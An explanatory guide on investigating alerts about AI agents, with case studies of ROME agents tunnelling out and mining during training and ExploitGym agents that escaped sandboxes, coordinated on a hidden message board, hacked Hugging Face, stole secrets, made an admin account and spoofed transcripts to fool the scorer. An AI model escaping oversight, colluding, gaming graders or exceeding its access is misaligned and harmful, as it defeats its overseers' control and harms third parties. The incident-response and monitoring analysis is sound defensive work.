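In the earlier reconciliation example, ancestry linked an unexplained download program (PID 4107) to a logged test run. After reading the program's arguments and the test's code, the investigator would check the history of the test file. If the agent added the download an hour earlier, the trace of that session shows what it had read just before. The agent could have added it because of the user's request, its own plan or hidden instructions on a web page. A colleague could also have added the download, in which case suspending the agent would not solve the problem.

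When an alert reports a changed pattern of tool use, the investigator can find the earliest affected session and check what else changed around that time, since there is no single process to trace.

### Testing a harmless explanation

Most alerts are false, so investigators get used to finding an innocent cause and may accept the first plausible one. It's safer to work out what else would have to be true if that explanation were right, and check it. If program 4107 only fetched a sample file, the file should be in the test folder, running the same test in a clean sandbox should start the same download, and the program should have sent out very little data. If the network log shows that it uploaded 40 megabytes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

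Confirmation should come from a record that the agent can't write to. The agent's explanation can suggest where to look, but it isn't evidence.

Investigators can also easily make the mistake of assuming that an activity is permitted once they know its source. An investigator who has traced a network scan to a security test still needs to check whether the test allows the agent to scan that network.

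### Looking for the same sign elsewhere

Before closing the alert, the investigator should search other sessions for the same program, destination, file fingerprint or sequence of calls. The search should include sessions that raised no alert and any service that several agents share.

Alerts often cover only part of an intrusion. *SecRespond* (2026) is a set of test cases for AI agents that investigate compromised machines. In one case, two alerts flagged a remote-control program and its outgoing connection. The intruder had also set up a way back in, which raised no alert and was visible only on the disk. An investigator who removed the program and closed both alerts would have left the intruder with access.

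### Continue, suspend or isolate

Suspending an agent means pausing its processes and starting no new sessions. Isolating it also means cutting its machine off from the network and revoking its credentials. If an agent is only suspended, its credentials still work, so a scheduled job or a process on another machine could use them.

| Finding | Urgency | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted compiler under a logged command, with no outside connection | This week | Confirm the cause and add the compiler to the expected list |
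| Tool use changed in many sessions on the same day | Today | Check for updates and rerun the fixed tasks |
| A server still running after its session | Today | Check who can reach it, then stop it |
| The collector has stopped | Within minutes | Pause agents with access to important systems until it works |
| A permitted tool used for an irreversible action that nobody requested | Within minutes | Suspend the agent and find the instruction behind the action |
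| An unexplained process sending data to an unfamiliar address | Immediately | Freeze the agent, list its connections and block the address |
| The same unexplained activity in several supposedly separate sessions | Immediately | Suspend every session that shares a service with them |
| A hidden process, a new administrator account or an altered log | Immediately | Isolate the machine and use records from outside it |

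The person on call should be able to suspend an agent without asking a manager, because a suspension is easy to reverse. Before anyone restarts the agent, a second person should confirm that somebody has found and fixed the cause.

### The cost of suspending too early or too late

A rough calculation can help with uncertain alerts. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent in that case, and *C* the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile if *pH* > *C*, or equivalently if

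*p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose an hour's pause costs $500 in lost work. If the agent can reach a customer database and could do $50,000 of damage in that hour, the operator should pause it whenever *p* exceeds 1%. Any alert from the regression detector described earlier, which has a precision of about 7.6%, would therefore justify a pause. If the agent works in a sandbox and could do at most $2,000 of damage, the threshold rises to 25%, and the investigator can investigate further before deciding whether to pause it.

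The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of acting early. A pause can interrupt a database change halfway through. Frequent needless pauses annoy the people who depend on the agent, who may then press the supervisor to raise the alert threshold. Once an agent has stopped, the investigator can't observe which systems it would have contacted next.

Acting late gives harm more time to spread and evidence more time to disappear, and it can lead to a much longer interruption. After the Hugging Face intrusion described below, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Concerns about an upcoming model's cyber capabilities also contributed to that decision.

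### Mining on the ROME training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, a model designed for agent work, and describes an incident during its training. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

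The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network rule or a break-in from outside. When the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and training records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model logs contained the calls that had led to it.

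In one case, the agent had opened a tunnel from a cloud server to an outside address, which could have given someone remote access to the server. It had also used the team's graphics processors for mining. None of the task prompts had asked for either.

The team discovered the activity through the firewall's record, not the training curves it was already watching. The model logs contained the relevant tool calls, but the team had no reason to search them until it saw the firewall's record. The activity was mostly unusual, in the sense used earlier, rather than unlogged. A baseline of network destinations might have flagged the tunnel, and a comparison of expected and actual processor use might have flagged the mining, but *Let It Flow* doesn't report a test of either.

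The firewall alone couldn't have identified the agent as the source, because it recorded traffic from servers and not from tool calls. The investigation worked because the team still had logs from earlier runs. If it had deleted them after each run, it might have kept looking for an outside intruder.

After finding the cause, the team combined the logs from its whole data set and sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories. This was the right next step, but the account doesn't include a count for any category.

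The match in time and the logged calls are good evidence that the agent issued the commands, but the evidence about why it did so is weaker. *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as a spontaneous side effect of reinforcement learning, but its account of the incident includes no log excerpts and doesn't report whether anyone checked the files the agent had read for hidden instructions. Hidden instructions were worth ruling out because some of the training tasks came from a pool of more than 20,000 public code repositories. The account also omits how long the mining lasted and when someone stopped it, so readers can't tell how quickly the team responded.

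### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, in sandboxes that had no direct internet access. Some reached the internet anyway, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

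Two detailed reports appeared on August 26, one by OpenAI and the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of who responded and when comes only from OpenAI.

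All times in this table are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and disallowed internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
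| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after an internal software service failed | Responders found an unauthorised account, preserved the service's storage and began a rebuild |
| July 7 | – | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| July 8–13 | Agents set up a new message board and later broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's report mentions no alert or response |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its data was affected |
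| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in preserved files | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

### Three early warnings

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the intrusion. The responders found where the scanning came from and discovered that agents were using Artifactory, a shared software service, as a message board. The run continued anyway. OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons, but scanning a network can easily look like part of a cybersecurity test. The responders seem not to have settled whether the test permitted the activity.

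On July 5, the responders did well to take the service offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials. However, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although other responders had found it on June 27. The evaluations resumed two days later. Agents were back on the public internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

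A search for earlier alerts about the same service would have connected the two cases. It might also have led to the observations from May. Together, the three warnings suggested that agents were repeatedly cooperating and leaving their sandboxes, but each one alone could be mistaken for a technical fault.

During the months when the earlier message board was in use, OpenAI had also trained the main model involved. A baseline built from those sessions would have been contaminated, so use of the board could have appeared normal.

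In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives by email that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible. The *Times* saw the messages, but its sources are anonymous.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

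OpenAI had meant to keep the ExploitGym agents apart, but Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored more than for the answers.

A monitor that reviews each session separately can easily miss this kind of cooperation. One agent's odd requests to a software service might look like failed attempts to install something. The pattern is much clearer in the service's records. In an initial inspection of the part of the service's storage that contained the board, Wijk and colleagues found that less than 5% of the entries other than messages looked like ordinary use. A simple comparison of the entries with the packages that agents normally request would probably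 have exposed the board, although neither report describes such a test.

OpenAI's figures also suggest which sessions to monitor most closely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part when they had more time to reason. An operator could therefore limit how long agents work on tasks that seem impossible, or give long unsuccessful sessions a lower alert threshold.

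### Altered transcripts

Many agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

Some succeeded on a small scale. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) contained a tool call showing a different command from the one that had run. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were obvious experiments of this kind. They didn't find an agent that had successfully changed older entries, but they couldn't rule it out.

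Checking against an independent record could reveal such a substitution. But some agents in this incident had taken full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so the supervisor would have needed records from the host or the network.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received, but neither report explains the difference.

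### From the July 19 alert to a shutdown

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert on July 19 and the first action to stop the runs. By then, agents had read 956 secrets from a system that stores passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents had also created a new administrator account.

At 17:11, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, computing resources that the agents had created were deleted. OpenAI's timeline doesn't show who or what deleted them. If the agents did, an earlier freeze could have preserved them as evidence.

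The responders solved the case using other evidence that survived. The agents had stored files in an outside account, and OpenAI preserved the files before removing them from public view. They included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI had a reason to contact the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own investigation, so both companies were probably investigating the same event. If the responders had only deleted the files, making the connection might have taken much longer.

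The models kept running after ExploitGym was stopped. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the affected model family by July 23, but it found and shut down one more version on July 29. An operator needs a current list of where each model runs, or it may miss a copy when suspending a model.

### Missing data and ignored data

Some of the data were missing. Container resets had removed parts of many transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Some agents also communicated through other services, which the copy of the main board didn't cover.

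OpenAI made that copy on July 20. By then, the agents had enough access to change the messages relatively easily. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board much, but an earlier copy would have shown whether they did.

None of these gaps explains the late response, because most of the data from July 8 to 13 existed at the time but nobody was examining it. The transcripts contained the agents' reasoning, which was often explicit about cheating, and the board's messages were in the software service's storage. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but it had focused on internal coding agents rather than research and testing.

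People had examined part of the data in May, on June 27 and on July 5. A rule requiring responders to pause the tests until they understood the activity could have changed what happened next, whereas more logging would have made little difference. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

The amount of data also made the investigation difficult. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read them, with free usage worth an estimated $400,000. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also missed evidence, including altered tool calls by the agent that had founded the board. An unrelated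 model would avoid some of this risk, but a person should still check a random sample of its conclusions.

Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion, from which its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These records are useful because agents on OpenAI's machines can't remove them by tampering with their own transcripts, though the agents had also gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

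### OpenAI's 30-minute target

After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and evaluation runs. The system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

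Pausing by default is a good rule because the activity then doesn't continue while people are unsure about it. On July 19, the rule would have stopped the runs by about 13:00, even if the notification had taken the full 30 minutes. That is before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. This assumes that OpenAI would have classified the alert as serious and identified the right runs in time.

OpenAI claims its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach.

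The company tested its own system on an incident it had already studied, and the published figures don't include a false-positive rate for ordinary training runs. It is also unclear which point the replay measures from. Agents first reached the internet through the rebuilt service about 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data to them, so the replay probably measures from a later escape. An alert a day earlier would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and no one acted on the alert on June 27.

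A later incident occurred in September, when a model reached the internet during training. Business Today reports that OpenAI's new system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, and its complaint describes what appears to be the same incident. According to International Business Times UK's summary of the complaint, OpenAI detected the activity within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Both accounts could be true if a reviewer opened the alert quickly but nobody stopped the run. In that case, the response would have taken far longer than OpenAI's target for serious alerts. Supervisors should measure both the time until someone reads an alert and the time until the agent stops.

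The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report instead describes an alert from its own monitoring on July 19 and the discovery of the connection on July 20. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested these allegations.

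OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The company also pointed to the two published reports, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards.
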